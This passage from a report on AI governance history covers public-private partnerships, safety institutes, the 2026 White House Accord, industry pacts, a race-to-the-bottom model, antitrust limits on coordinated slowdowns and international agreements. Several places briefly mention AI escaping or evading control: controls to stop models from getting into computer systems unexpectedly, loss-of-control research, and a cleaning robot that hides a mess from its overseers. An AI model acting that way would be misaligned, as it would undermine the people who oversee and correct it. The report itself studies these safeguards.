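- explain how it would respect patients' confidentiality in future trials;
- assess the effects on privacy, with specific steps to make the work transparent;
- commission an audit, which the regulator could publish.

The company gained access to public data in this partnership, whereas a safety partnership would have given the government access to the company's models, but the lessons carry over fairly well. A partner who hands over something sensitive, whether medical records or an unreleased model, needs an agreement that states exactly what the other side may do with it. The people affected also need to be told before the work begins. This partnership did neither, and the app's good purpose did not make up for that.

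Having an independent regulator also mattered, because the hospital and DeepMind both wanted the trial to succeed and had little reason to ask whether they were using too many records. The ICO did ask, but only 21 months after the agreement. In the 2010s, no regulator had comparable powers over the safety of a company's most capable AI. The ruling also held the hospital, not DeepMind, responsible for the failure, because data protection law made the hospital responsible for its patients' records. A public body that partners with a much more knowledgeable company can evidently end up with most of the legal risk.

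### Britain's sector deal and China's national platforms

Two larger partnerships dealt mainly with industrial policy. In April 2018 the British government and the technology industry announced an AI "sector deal" worth nearly £1 billion, including private money and some existing public funds. It paid for research, new PhD places and training for computing teachers. It also created an AI Council through which business leaders and academics could advise ministers. The part closest to governance was some funding for the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation, an advisory body.

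China gave companies a more formal role. In November 2017 its Ministry of Science and Technology chose four firms to lead "national open innovation platforms": Baidu for driverless cars, Alibaba for city management, Tencent for medical imaging and iFlytek for speech recognition. SenseTime joined in 2018 with computer vision, and ten more companies followed in 2019. The government expected each company to share its tools with smaller firms and researchers so that the whole industry would advance, but this access was not intended for inspecting the technology.

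The driverless car industry came closest to having a system for sharing safety information. According to the National Science and Technology Council, by May 2019 fourteen companies had followed guidance from the US Department of Transportation and published assessments of how they would make automated vehicles safe. The companies assessed themselves voluntarily, so the assessments were probably flattering. Still, they suggest that companies would tell a government something about safety if it asked a specific question. Nobody in government asked the developers of general AI for anything similar.

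### Testing agreements since 2023

Governments began to get access to advanced models only after ChatGPT made the technology a political issue. In November 2023 Britain founded the first AI safety institute, a state-backed body that tests advanced models, and the United States announced its own the same week. Other countries followed, and the institutes later formed an international network. In August 2024 the American institute signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic that gave it access to their major new models before and after release. Later that year, the American and British institutes jointly tested OpenAI's o1 and a new version of Anthropic's Claude before their release.

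These agreements provided early access and shared tests, which the partnerships of the 2010s had lacked. But they were voluntary. A company could refuse to take part or give the testers less time than they wanted, and neither institute could stop a release. An executive order that Joe Biden issued in October 2023 legally required American companies to report safety tests of their largest models to the government, but Donald Trump revoked it on his first day back in office, in January 2025.

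Both governments renamed their institutes in 2025. Britain's became the AI Security Institute in February, and ministers said it would focus on crime and national security and leave bias and free speech alone. The American institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in June. The Trump administration told it to work on demonstrable risks, such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, and to assess foreign AI systems.

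The new names partly reflected a retreat from safety for ordinary AI, since bias became a lower priority. For advanced AI, the change was smaller than the names suggest, because both institutes kept testing the most capable models and the British one continued to study how people might lose control of them. The renaming also showed that the institutes had little legal protection. Governments had created them without passing a law and could change their purpose with an announcement.

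Governments and companies now also fund safety research together. In July 2025 the British institute launched the Alignment Project, a £15 million fund for research on keeping advanced AI under human control. Its backers included the Canadian government's institute, several charities, Anthropic and Amazon's cloud business. Benkler's objection also applies here, because two of the funders sell the technology the researchers study. But because several governments and charities are involved, no single company has the position Amazon had in 2019.

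Incident reporting has developed through law. The EU's AI Act includes a reporting duty, and California's SB 53 requires large developers to report critical incidents to the state. Companies have good reasons to keep quiet about their failures, so it is not surprising that voluntary schemes made less progress on reporting than on testing.

### The White House Accord

The newest partnership is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which companies signed with Trump on 29 September 2026. "Super Intelligence" is his administration's name for AI in general. A task force led by the director of national intelligence and the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission oversees the Accord (Ruberry, 2026, *Trump unveils AI task force*). The task force had adopted its charter by mid-October (Gold, 2026, *White House's AI task force gets to work*).

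On 3 December, members of Trump's AI task force met Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX to set deadlines for safety measures, according to a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. By 31 December 2026, each company is to form an internal team and hire an external auditor to monitor the safety of its models. The companies are also to announce a process for internal controls by that date, partly to keep models from getting into computer systems in unexpected ways. Minimum standards for those controls are due by 31 January 2027, and the companies will "aim" to have an independent committee of each board review compliance by that date.

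The American government and the leading developers have agreed in writing that somebody should monitor whether models behave as intended, which goes well beyond anything from the 2010s.

But the Accord is not binding, as noted in a Semafor report quoted in Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026). Reuters mentioned no penalty for a company that misses a date. The Federal Trade Commission can sue companies that deceive consumers, so it might conceivably bring a case against a firm that publicly promised an audit and never held one, but this is an uncertain way to enforce a safety commitment.

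The auditors' independence is also in doubt, because the companies will hire them. Companies hire their financial auditors too, but the law sets out what those auditors must examine, and regulators can punish them for poor work. The Accord's auditors are due to start work a month before the companies must have minimum standards in place.

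## How did companies and researchers cooperate without governments, and why was it hard?

In the late 2010s, AI companies and researchers also made agreements among themselves, without governments. They wrote research agendas together, founded a joint organisation and signed principles, and OpenAI promised to drop out of a race under certain conditions. Several of these agreements dealt directly with advanced AI, unlike most government partnerships. But nobody could enforce the agreements, and the companies had commercial reasons to hurry.

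### Four kinds of agreement

Joint research papers were the easiest form of cooperation to arrange. In June 2016, six people from Google, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley wrote *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, mostly using an imaginary cleaning robot as their example. They asked how to stop the robot from knocking over a vase in its way, or from covering up a mess so that it no longer sees it. They also asked how it could learn from only occasional human checks, how it could experiment without putting a wet mop in an electrical socket, and how it would behave in a building unlike those it had trained in. OpenAI and DeepMind published joint work on learning from human judgement in 2017. In February 2018, 26 authors from universities, companies and non-profits published a report on the malicious use of AI.

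A joint paper commits its authors to little beyond finishing it, and they all get credit if it is good, so there is hardly anything to enforce. For the same reason, it does not bind their employers. Google and OpenAI never promised to solve any of the five problems in "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" before building more capable systems.

The Partnership on AI was more formal. Amazon, Facebook, Google, DeepMind, IBM and Microsoft announced it on 28 September 2016. Apple and OpenAI joined in 2017, and by 2020 it had about 100 members, including universities and human rights groups. Companies and other organisations held equal numbers of board seats. Members supported eight tenets, which included working to make AI reliable and secure and opposing uses that violate human rights. One of its subjects was "safety-critical AI", such as AI used in health care and transport.

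The Partnership on AI could publish advice and arrange meetings, but it had no inspectors or penalties. Access Now, a digital rights group, left in October 2020 because it had seen no sign that the Partnership was changing its corporate members' attitudes. Baidu, the first Chinese company to join, left the same year, so the Partnership could do little about rivalry between states.

The Asilomar principles came out of the Future of Life Institute's conference in January 2017. The organisers kept only the 23 principles that at least 90 percent of the participants supported. These include cooperation between teams developing AI to avoid cutting corners on safety, and strict controls on AI systems that improve or copy themselves. More than 1,000 AI researchers signed the list, including Demis Hassabis, who ran DeepMind, and Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist.

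However, they signed as individuals, so the principles did not bind their employers. No organisation was responsible for defining corner-cutting or checking for it. The 90 percent rule probably made this worse, because vague principles are much easier to agree on than precise ones.

The boldest promise was in OpenAI's April 2018 Charter. OpenAI was concerned that the last stage of building general AI would become a race with too little time for safety precautions. If a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building it first, OpenAI would stop competing with that project and start helping it. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance of success within two years.

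No other company made the same promise. OpenAI would judge for itself whether a rival was careful enough and how likely it was to succeed, and it left the details to case-by-case agreements. Its board could in principle have enforced the promise, but turned out to have less power than it seemed. When the board dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive in November 2023, pressure from staff and investors brought him back within five days.

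In 2023, OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* still cited the promise as a source of better incentives. Altman's *Our principles* (2026), a new statement of how the company would operate, left it out. Desmarais concluded in *OpenAI just changed its principles. Here’s what’s changing* (2026) that OpenAI would no longer step aside for a safer competitor. That may be too strong, since the Charter was still on OpenAI's website in June 2026 and Altman did not say that he was replacing it. He wrote that OpenAI expected to work with governments and other developers at times to solve serious safety problems "before proceeding further". But this is much vaguer than the Charter, because it does not say what would trigger such work or mention giving up the lead.

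### The release of GPT-2

OpenAI first tested its ideas about caution on GPT-2, a language model it announced on 14 February 2019. GPT-2 could continue almost any text fairly convincingly. The full model had 1.5 billion parameters, the numbers that a program adjusts as it learns. OpenAI published only a version about a twelfth of that size, because it feared that people would use the full model to mass-produce fake news, spam and abuse, or to impersonate others. OpenAI had already predicted in its Charter that safety and security concerns would lead it to publish less.

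OpenAI released larger versions of GPT-2 in May and August, and the full model in November. It also gave outside researchers access to study the risks. A team at Cornell asked people to rate how credible they found the model's writing. The full model scored 6.91 out of 10, only slightly above the 6.72 scored by the version half its size. Researchers at the Middlebury Institute in California found that extremists could adapt GPT-2 to write propaganda. In November, the company said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse.

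OpenAI wanted other laboratories to think about misuse before publishing, consider releasing models in stages, and help develop shared norms for publication. It knew that some of them could build a similar model. It hoped only that withholding the full version would mean fewer groups could build one and give everyone more time to talk.

The responses varied. The Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence and the University of Washington built Grover, a program that could write and detect fake news, and at first gave the largest version only to researchers who applied for it. Nvidia trained a model more than five times as large as GPT-2 and published the code but not the trained model. Salesforce published a slightly larger model than GPT-2 in full. A student in Munich rebuilt GPT-2 but decided not to release his version after talking to OpenAI and others. Two graduate students at Brown University,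 who estimated that a replica would cost about $50,000 to train, released theirs in August, more than two months before OpenAI published the original.

Many researchers thought OpenAI was exaggerating the danger of GPT-2 to get publicity, and complained that they could not check its results. Altman now calls the worry about that danger "misplaced", but credits it with leading OpenAI to "iterative deployment", its practice of releasing gradually more capable systems so that society can adapt. The practice also suited the company's business. In 2020 OpenAI offered GPT-3 only as an online service, which let it both watch for misuse and charge for access. Holding back GPT-2 had brought mostly criticism, so it is not surprising that OpenAI stuck with a form of caution that also brought in revenue.

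### A model of a race to build AI

Researchers had been working on the theory of such races for several years. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presented a simple mathematical model. This is presumably the arms race model that Brundage later named as one of the few advances in AI strategy. In the model, several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability, a random number between 0 and µ, and chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is the probability that its AI works as intended rather than causing a disaster.

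Suppose one team has a capability of 0.8 and a safety level of 0.7, while its rival has 0.6 and 0.4. Subtracting safety from capability gives scores of 0.1 and 0.2, so the less capable and less careful team wins, and the chance of disaster is 60 percent. The other team's precautions make no difference because it never finishes its AI.

A team gets a payoff of 1 if its own AI succeeds and 0 if there is a disaster. If a rival's AI succeeds, it gets 1 − *e*, where *e* is the enmity between the teams. At an enmity of 0 a team does not mind who wins, and at 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. The number µ determines how much skill matters compared with taking risks, so if µ is large, a team gains little by skimping on safety.

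Armstrong and colleagues looked for the Nash equilibrium, the point at which no team can do better by changing its own safety level while the others keep theirs. For example, suppose two teams have µ = 1 and an enmity of 1, and neither knows its own capability or the other's. Both start at a safety level of 0.8. If one team lowers its level by 0.01, its chance of winning rises by about one percentage point. Winning is worth 0.8 more to it than losing, so it gains 0.008. But in the half of cases it would have won anyway, the risk of disaster rises by one percentage point, so it loses 0.005. The gain is larger than the loss, so both teams keep lowering their safety levels until they reach 0.5, where the two are equal.

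This lowers each team's expected payoff from 0.4 at the start to 0.25 at the equilibrium. In general, teams that know nothing about capability choose a safety level of µ/(*en*), capped at 1, where µ is how much capability matters, *e* is the enmity between teams, and *n* is the number of teams. Safety therefore falls with more teams or more enmity, and rises when capability matters more.

The following table applies the model's formulas to races with µ = 2. The percentages are the chance of disaster.

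| Teams | Enmity | Teams know no one's capability | Each team knows only its own | All teams know everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| 5 | 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

The least intuitive result is how information affects risk-taking. A team that knows it is weak knows it can win only by taking risks. If every team knows everyone's capability, the leader bases its precautions on its lead over the nearest rival. With an enmity of 1 and a lead of 0.3, the leader chooses a safety level of only 0.3, because it has to stay ahead of a rival that might take no precautions.

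There are exceptions. More competitors can make the race safer if teams know only their own capability and skill matters a great deal, because it becomes unlikely that all of them are weak. With µ = 5 and an enmity of 0.5, the risk falls from 3 percent with two teams to 1.3 percent with five. When both skill and enmity matter little, it can also be safer for teams to know everyone's capability than only their own. In a two-team race where µ and enmity are both 0.5, the risk is 78 percent if teams know only their own capability, 67 percent if they know everyone's, and 50 percent if they know no team's capability, including their own.

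Armstrong and colleagues suggested encouraging teams to merge, building trust between them, and favouring kinds of research in which taking risks brings little advantage. OpenAI's promise in the Charter to help a careful rival win fits this advice well, because a company willing to do that has little enmity towards the rival, and if the two joined forces there would be one fewer team.

The percentages are not forecasts, because the model has only one race, every precaution slows a team down, and no team has customers, regulators or a reputation to worry about. Real precautions sometimes help a company. Learning from human judgement, for example, later made language models more useful. But the model shows that teams that all care about avoiding disaster can still end up with much less safety than any of them wants.

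### Responsible development as a collective action problem

*The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, July 2019) made a similar argument in ordinary business terms. All three authors were working with OpenAI, which had an interest in its rivals' restraint. Responsible development takes time and money, because a company has to test its systems, study their effects and sometimes delay or abandon a profitable product. If being first is valuable, a careful company may lose to a careless one. Economists call this a collective action problem: the companies might all prefer everyone to be careful, yet each might still cut back on safety because it expects the others to.

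Companies could cooperate on safety by agreeing on a minimum level of care, and still compete to build better products. Some collective action problems are good for the public. A price war, for example, hurts companies but lowers prices for customers, whereas a race to cut safety can hurt both companies and customers.

Askell and colleagues described the problem as a game between two companies. Let *a* be a company's payoff if both are careful, *b* its payoff if only it is careful, *c* its payoff if only its rival is careful, and *d* its payoff if neither is. If it thinks its rival will be careful with probability *p*, it should be careful when

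*pa* + (1 − *p*)*b* > *pc* + (1 − *p*)*d*.

The five factors that favour cooperation come from this inequality:

- high trust, which means a high *p*;
- shared upside, a large benefit if everyone is careful (*a*);
- low exposure, a small loss for a company that is careful alone (*b*);
- low advantage, a small gain from exploiting a careful rival (*c*);
- shared downside, a bad result for everyone if nobody is careful (*d*).

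For example, suppose *a* is 3, *b* is 0, *c* is 4 and *d* is 1. A company then gains 1 by being careless whatever its rival does, so even complete trust would not make it careful. If *c* falls to 2, the company should be careful as long as it thinks its rival is more than 50 percent likely to be careful too. If *d* also falls to 0.5, a likelihood of just over a third is enough. Promises and friendly meetings can therefore work only after something has reduced the gain from being careless.

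Askell and colleagues proposed four strategies. Companies and researchers should correct false beliefs about AI, such as the idea that its risks can safely be ignored or that developers' interests conflict more than they really do. They should work together on problems such as safety benchmarks and proofs that software behaves correctly. Developers should open more of their work to outsiders, for example by explaining release decisions, letting visitors into the laboratory, or paying people to find flaws. Governments, donors, customers and companies should reward high standards, perhaps with early access to new computer hardware, or punish low ones.

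In the race model, teams become more reckless as they learn about one another's capabilities. The proposal for openness may avoid this problem, because companies can show each other what precautions they take without revealing how close they are to a breakthrough. This is hard because a useful safety test usually reveals something about what a system can do. Askell and colleagues did not want complete openness, and suggested that companies increase it gradually, so that no company has to risk much at once.

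Other industries had tried similar schemes with mixed results. American chemical companies set up a programme called Responsible Care, and nuclear power companies set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which inspects plants and spreads good practice. People generally consider the nuclear scheme more successful. Askell and colleagues suggested that this may be because a government regulator can monitor it and impose real penalties. If so, AI companies' agreements also needed a government to monitor and enforce them.

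### How the agreements measured up

The four kinds of agreement look rather weak on these factors. The ratings below are rough estimates of how much each kind improved the conditions for cooperation.

| Agreement | Trust | Shared upside | Low exposure | Low advantage | Shared downside |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joint papers | A little | A lot | A little | A little | A little |
| Partnership on AI | A little | A little | No | No | No |
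| Asilomar principles | A little | A little | No | No | A little |
| OpenAI Charter | A little | A little | For rivals only | No | A little |

Joint papers are the most successful form of cooperation because a published solution helps everyone. If someone finds a quick way to make a system safe, a careful company loses less time by using it and a careless one saves less by ignoring it. The Partnership on AI gave people from rival companies a place to meet, but it did not change what a company would gain or lose by being careless.

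Askell and colleagues gave the Asilomar principles some credit for making it public that many people wanted to avoid an arms race. This helps because a company is more likely to hold back if it knows others share its concern. But it can't tell from a list of individual signatures what a rival company will do under pressure.

The Charter could have reassured a careful rival that OpenAI would not try to overtake it at the last moment. But it left OpenAI more exposed, because no rival had made the same promise. OpenAI had a similar problem with GPT-2, when it drew criticism for holding back a model while others were free to publish theirs.

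Apart from joint papers, which helped a little, none of the agreements reduced the advantage a company could gain by being careless. A company that broke an agreement would have faced embarrassment and perhaps staff protests, like those at Google over Project Maven, but it could have kept any lead it gained.

### Would customers and courts have been enough?

One objection is that companies already have good reasons to make safe products. Customers avoid dangerous ones, injured people sue, and regulators impose fines. Drug companies also gain a lot by being first to market, but they do not usually race to sell untested medicines.

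Askell and colleagues agreed that these incentives work in many industries, but thought they were weaker in AI. Drug companies are careful largely because regulators and courts penalize carelessness, and in 2019 there was little law specifically about AI. Customers could not judge the safety of a complex model, and even its developers often could not explain its decisions. Many of the people it harmed might not be customers. For instance, when a court buys software to predict reoffending, a wrong prediction can send a defendant to prison.

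The incentives are weakest for the worst accidents. A company can't pay more in damages than it owns, so it has little financial reason to distinguish a disaster that would bankrupt it from one a hundred times worse. Courts and regulators might also react too late if AI advanced suddenly. Good rules were hard to design because officials did not understand the technology well and companies could move to another country.

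A mistake Google made in 2023 supports both sides. The company hurried to answer ChatGPT with its own chatbot, Bard, and published an advertisement in which Bard got a fact about a space telescope wrong. Google's parent company lost about $100 billion in market value that day. Investors can evidently punish a visible error severely, but any astronomer could easily spot this one. Customers and investors cannot react the same way to a hidden flaw that has not yet caused harm.

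Askell and colleagues did not claim that a dangerous race was inevitable. They acknowledged that companies often do better by entering a market late, when they can copy the leader and learn from its mistakes. To study a bad case, they assumed that companies cared only about profit, though they did not believe this. Their argument holds only if being first brings at least a moderate advantage, and they left open whether it would. The rush after ChatGPT suggests that companies thought it did.

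### Cooperation and antitrust law in 2026

In July 2023 Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum, a more specialised organisation than the Partnership on AI, to share information about the safety of the most capable models. Amazon and Meta joined later. According to Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* (2026), the forum has no start-ups among its members and does not include Elon Musk's SpaceXAI. In 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models, but only ones that were already public. The International Center for Law & Economics noted a suggestion that antitrust law may discourage companies from going further.

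Antitrust law forbids competitors to make agreements that restrict trade. *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) explains why this could be a problem for safety. American courts weigh the benefits of most agreements between competitors against the harm, but they condemn some kinds, including agreements to limit output, without considering the reasons for them. A joint pause in AI development could look very much like an agreement to limit output. Safety may not be a good defence even if a court weighs the benefits. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected an engineering association's argument that price competition would endanger the public.

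A pause is more likely to hold if companies commit to it, notify each other, check compliance and punish cheating. But Felstead pointed out that these same measures help to prove that an illegal agreement exists. Each company can pause on its own without much legal risk, but it would have no assurance that its rivals would follow.

Askell and colleagues warned in 2019 that joint research must comply with antitrust law, and referred readers to guidelines that the American authorities had issued in 2000. The authorities withdrew those guidelines in late 2024. Felstead argued in Lawfare in March 2026 that even a perceived threat from enforcers can deter cautious companies. The head of the Frontier Model Forum has testified that antitrust concerns had kept its members from even discussing how to stop Chinese companies from copying their models' abilities. Just Security reported this in an article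 whose writers had advised on a bill to change the law, so they had a reason to emphasise the legal obstacles, but they acknowledged that commercial competition and personal rivalries may also keep companies from cooperating.

Two Democrats and two Republicans introduced that bill in July 2026. According to the *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act One Pager* (2026) from Senator Schiff's office, it would give companies a legal defence only if they cooperated in good faith to address certain risks. These include AI that helps with biological weapons and AI that people can no longer oversee or switch off. Companies could agree to delay a model if they told the Justice Department first.

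The question became urgent on 12 September 2026, when Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, published an essay calling on developers to slow down. Musk, Altman and Hassabis all publicly supported him within nine hours, according to *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026). Six days later, four people who pay for the companies' chatbots sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI. They argued that the leaders had made an illegal agreement that would reduce the value of subscriptions, according to the Associated Press article *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026). The subscribers did not object to a company slowing down by itself, or to companies asking the government for regulation or an exemption.

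To win, the subscribers would have to prove that the companies made an agreement. Public statements that Amodei was right seem fairly weak evidence of one, although the subscribers also cite a July statement in which senior employees of several laboratories asked for government support for a global slowdown. But a company has to pay lawyers even if it wins, and the case might make executives more reluctant to discuss safety with competitors.

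Amodei had asked the government for a narrow waiver for some conversations about safety. Altman replied that companies did not need to wait for an exemption before starting work. Some senators wanted to add an antitrust exemption to a defence bill (Gold, 2026, *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*), but Senator Josh Hawley said there was "no world" in which he would agree to one for such powerful companies. The chairman of the Federal Trade Commission questioned the sincerity of companies that wanted both regulation and an exemption (Law360, *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*). The companies later asked Congress and regulators for a broad exemption that would let them coordinate a slowdown, and the Trump administration dismissed the request as "moat-digging", meaning an attempt to keep competitors out (Law360, *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants'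 Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*).

That suspicion is reasonable. The largest developers could use a safety agreement to protect their lead, and industries have used safety as an excuse to restrict competition before. An antitrust expert made this point in *AI & Antitrust* (2026), for which the U.S. Chamber of Commerce asked a panel whether companies needed special protection to coordinate a slowdown. Most panelists rejected a formal exemption but thought guidance from the authorities would be useful. One preferred regulation, arguing that the main developers had already shown they lacked the right incentives.

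Guidance would be easier to change than a law if it turned out badly, but it would not have prevented the September lawsuit, because private citizens and state governments can still sue over agreements that the authorities have said they will leave alone. Felstead thought the cleanest solution would be a law that required developers to stop when their models reached certain levels of danger, since companies that obey a law are not conspiring. In June he saw no sign that Congress was about to pass one.

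## What did states agree on, and what stopped them from going further?

If one country makes its developers stop at a certain level of danger, developers elsewhere can carry on, so only an agreement between states could cover all of them. Between May 2019 and June 2020, governments made four agreements about AI, while national standards bodies worked on technical rules. Neither the agreements nor the rules were legally binding, and the agreements did not mention advanced AI.

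| Agreement | Parties | Check on compliance |
|---|---|---|
| OECD principles (May 2019) | 36 OECD members and six other countries | OECD reviews, mostly using governments' own reports |
| G20 principles (June 2019) | 19 countries and the EU, including China and Russia | No official check |
| Global Partnership on AI (June 2020) | 14 countries and the EU | None, since members promised nothing specific |
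| Guiding principles on autonomous weapons (November 2019) | 125 parties to a UN weapons convention | None |
| Technical standards (from 2017) | Standards bodies from about 30 countries | Private auditors, in later years |

### The OECD and G20 principles

The OECD's *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2019) came closest to a real commitment. It contains five principles for everyone who builds or runs AI systems and five recommendations for governments. The United States signed, as did the non-members Argentina, Brazil, Colombia, Costa Rica, Peru and Romania (OECD, 2019). China and Russia did not sign.

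On safety, the signatories agreed that AI systems should work properly in normal use, under foreseeable misuse and in other adverse conditions, and should not pose "unreasonable safety risk". They also agreed that developers should keep records that let others trace how a system reached its results, and should manage risks at every stage of the system's life. The OECD did not define "unreasonable" or say who should decide which risks were unreasonable.

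This principle is broad enough to cover advanced AI, but the definition of an AI system shows that its drafters had simpler systems in mind. They described a machine that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions "for a given set of human-defined objectives", which leaves little room for the worry that a system might learn to pursue goals nobody chose. In November 2023 the OECD changed the phrase to "explicit or implicit objectives" in an update to keep the definition technically accurate. In May 2024 it added that people should be able to override, repair or safely shut down a system that risks causing undue harm or behaves in undesired ways. Bostrom had suggested research on this problem to the White House eight years earlier.

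An OECD recommendation has no legal force, but the organisation expects governments to do their best to follow it. The council asked for a report on progress after five years. For that report, the OECD (2024) relied mainly on a twice-yearly survey in which officials list their own countries' AI policies. By January 2024, officials in 70 jurisdictions had listed 1,020 initiatives, and the OECD concluded that governments were putting the principles into practice.

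A list like this shows that governments were busy, but not whether any AI system had become safer, and officials had little reason to report their own failures. Many of the initiatives would probably have existed anyway, since governments were already writing national strategies. The principles had a clearer effect on vocabulary. The EU's AI Act and a Council of Europe convention on AI both use the OECD's updated definition, which makes it easier to keep different countries' laws compatible.

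The G20, a group of large economies, copied the five principles less than three weeks after the OECD adopted them. Its ministers called the principles "non-binding" in their statement after meeting in Japan (G20, 2019). In the annex, the G20 "supports" the principles but only "takes note of" the recommendations to governments, which in diplomatic language means acknowledging them without agreeing to them.

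The G20 version mattered because the United States, China and Russia had all approved the same sentence about safe AI by June 2019. It was easy to approve because no government had to change anything it was doing. The ministers were more interested in investment, start-ups and helping small companies adopt AI. The problems they listed were jobs, privacy, security, ethics and gaps in access to technology.

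Outsiders sometimes checked whether states kept promises of this kind. In August 2019 the G7, a smaller group of rich democracies, promised to "continue to explore ways to advance our work on AI" and to share research. The G7 Research Group at the University of Toronto later graded each member, and its *2019 G7 Biarritz Summit Final Compliance Report* (2020) gave full marks to Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan and Britain. The grades were of little use as a check, because the promise was so vague that it would have been hard to break.

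### The Global Partnership on AI

Canada and France wanted something more ambitious, a standing body of experts. Their *Canada-France Statement on Artificial Intelligence* (2018) predicted that AI would soon influence all human activity. That December they proposed an International Panel on Artificial Intelligence, modelled on the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, whose scientists review climate research for governments. Such a panel could have told governments, with some authority, how quickly AI was advancing and how dangerous it might become.

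But that was not its stated purpose. The mandate that the Prime Minister of Canada published lists eight suggested themes, including privacy, the future of work, human rights, and "acceptance and adoption of AI". None concerns accidents or loss of control. Still, the themes were only examples, and the panel was also supposed to look at scientific advances, foresight and geopolitics. If its members had become worried about advanced AI, they could have studied it without a new mandate.

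By January 2020, every G7 member except the United States supported the plan. Lynne Parker, the deputy chief technology officer at the White House, told WIRED that the proposed group "could be too heavy-handed". She also said that it would duplicate the OECD's work.

The first objection made some sense for an administration that opposed AI regulation. The body could only give advice, but advice from an AI panel as prestigious as the climate panel could lead to regulation. The climate panel published its first report in 1990, and governments agreed on a climate treaty two years later. The second objection has held up well, since the OECD eventually absorbed the project.

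Cédric O, France's digital minister, pointed to China to try to persuade the Americans to join the group. He argued that without common rules, Western countries might end up with AI that governments use to control their populations. The White House agreed in May 2020 and gave a similar reason. Michael Kratsios, its chief technology officer, said that democracies needed shared principles to counter China's record of "twisting technology", according to the Associated Press' *US Joins International AI Panel*. In the negotiations, he had also secured a clear understanding that the group "would not be a standard-setting or policy-making body".

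By then the panel had become the Global Partnership on AI. The *Joint statement from founding members of the Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence* (2020) announced working groups on responsible AI, data governance, the future of work, and innovation and commercialisation. The founders also asked their experts to look at how AI could help with COVID-19. They did not set up a group on safety or very capable systems.

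Rivalry with China helped complete the partnership's membership, but it also made the partnership much less useful for managing that rivalry. Democracies had formed it partly to oppose Chinese technology, so they were never likely to use it to negotiate with China about a race to build advanced AI.

In July 2024 the partnership merged into the OECD's work on AI. The OECD (2024) said the new arrangement would begin with 44 countries. *Two global AI initiatives merge, aim to involve more developing countries* (Science|Business, 2024) described the merger as a sign of how hard it was to reach a global consensus. The merger also removed the duplication that Parker had complained about.

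The idea of a climate-style panel returned after ChatGPT, this time with advanced AI as a main subject. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, led an *International AI Safety Report* with advisers from about 30 countries. Its first full edition came out in January 2025 and covered loss of control as well as misuse. In August 2025 the UN General Assembly created a separate scientific panel of 40 experts and an annual Global Dialogue on AI Governance where governments could discuss the panel's findings. It scheduled the first two dialogues for Geneva in July 2026 and New York in 2027.

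The assembly appointed the panel's members in February 2026 by 117 votes to two, with the United States voting against. The panel is not allowed to study military AI, and it can summarise evidence but not tell governments what to do. It therefore resembles the panel Canada and France first proposed about seven years earlier. China is taking part, but the United States does not support it.

### Autonomous weapons

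The most detailed talks of the period were about weapons that choose and attack targets without a person approving each strike. Governments held these talks under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 UN treaty that restricts weapons such as blinding lasers. Informal meetings began in 2014, and in November 2019 the parties adopted 11 guiding principles.

States agreed that the laws of war apply to autonomous weapons and that people must remain responsible for using them, because nobody can transfer accountability to a machine. They also agreed to assess and reduce risks while designing, testing and deploying such weapons, and to consider the danger that hackers or terrorists might get hold of them. They did not define an autonomous weapon or say how much human control was enough. Each government is supposed to check whether its own new weapons are lawful, but it doesn't have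 to publish the result.

The parties decide by consensus, so a single government can block a treaty. By the end of 2019, about 30 countries wanted a ban, while the United States, Russia and Israel were among those that opposed negotiating one.

In a paper for the April 2018 talks, China defined unacceptable autonomous weapons as ones that, among other things, nobody can switch off once they have started and that can teach themselves new abilities beyond what people expect. This describes fairly well what people feared from advanced AI, and is probably the nearest any government came to the subject in these talks. But hardly any army was planning to build such a weapon, so China could support a ban on using them and still develop nearly everything it wanted.

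On 21 November 2026, seven years after the guiding principles, a review conference in Geneva agreed to spend up to two more years developing rules on autonomous weapons, but left open whether they will be binding. Experts are to draft the text, according to The Science Diplomat's *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (2026). About 100 countries had wanted binding rules soon, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed this, according to a Reuters report in The News International's *'Killer robots'* (2026).

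Reporters disagreed about whether this was progress. *'You cannot hold a machine accountable'* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that the 128 parties had put off the issue because Russia blocked formal negotiations. *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026), an Associated Press article published by ABC News, described efforts to set rules as having "run aground". A diplomat who wanted new laws told Reuters that the outcome was "disappointing but could have been much worse". That seems about right, since the parties have at last said that they will write rules, but Russia and others can still refuse to accept them in 2028.

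Supporters of a treaty could negotiate one outside the convention. When talks on landmines there produced only weak limits in 1996, a group of governments left and negotiated a full ban in little more than a year. The United States, Russia and China never joined, but the ban still reduced the use of landmines because many other countries had been using them. This approach would work much less well for advanced AI because nearly all the leading developers are in the United States or China, and a treaty without those two countries would cover almost none of them.

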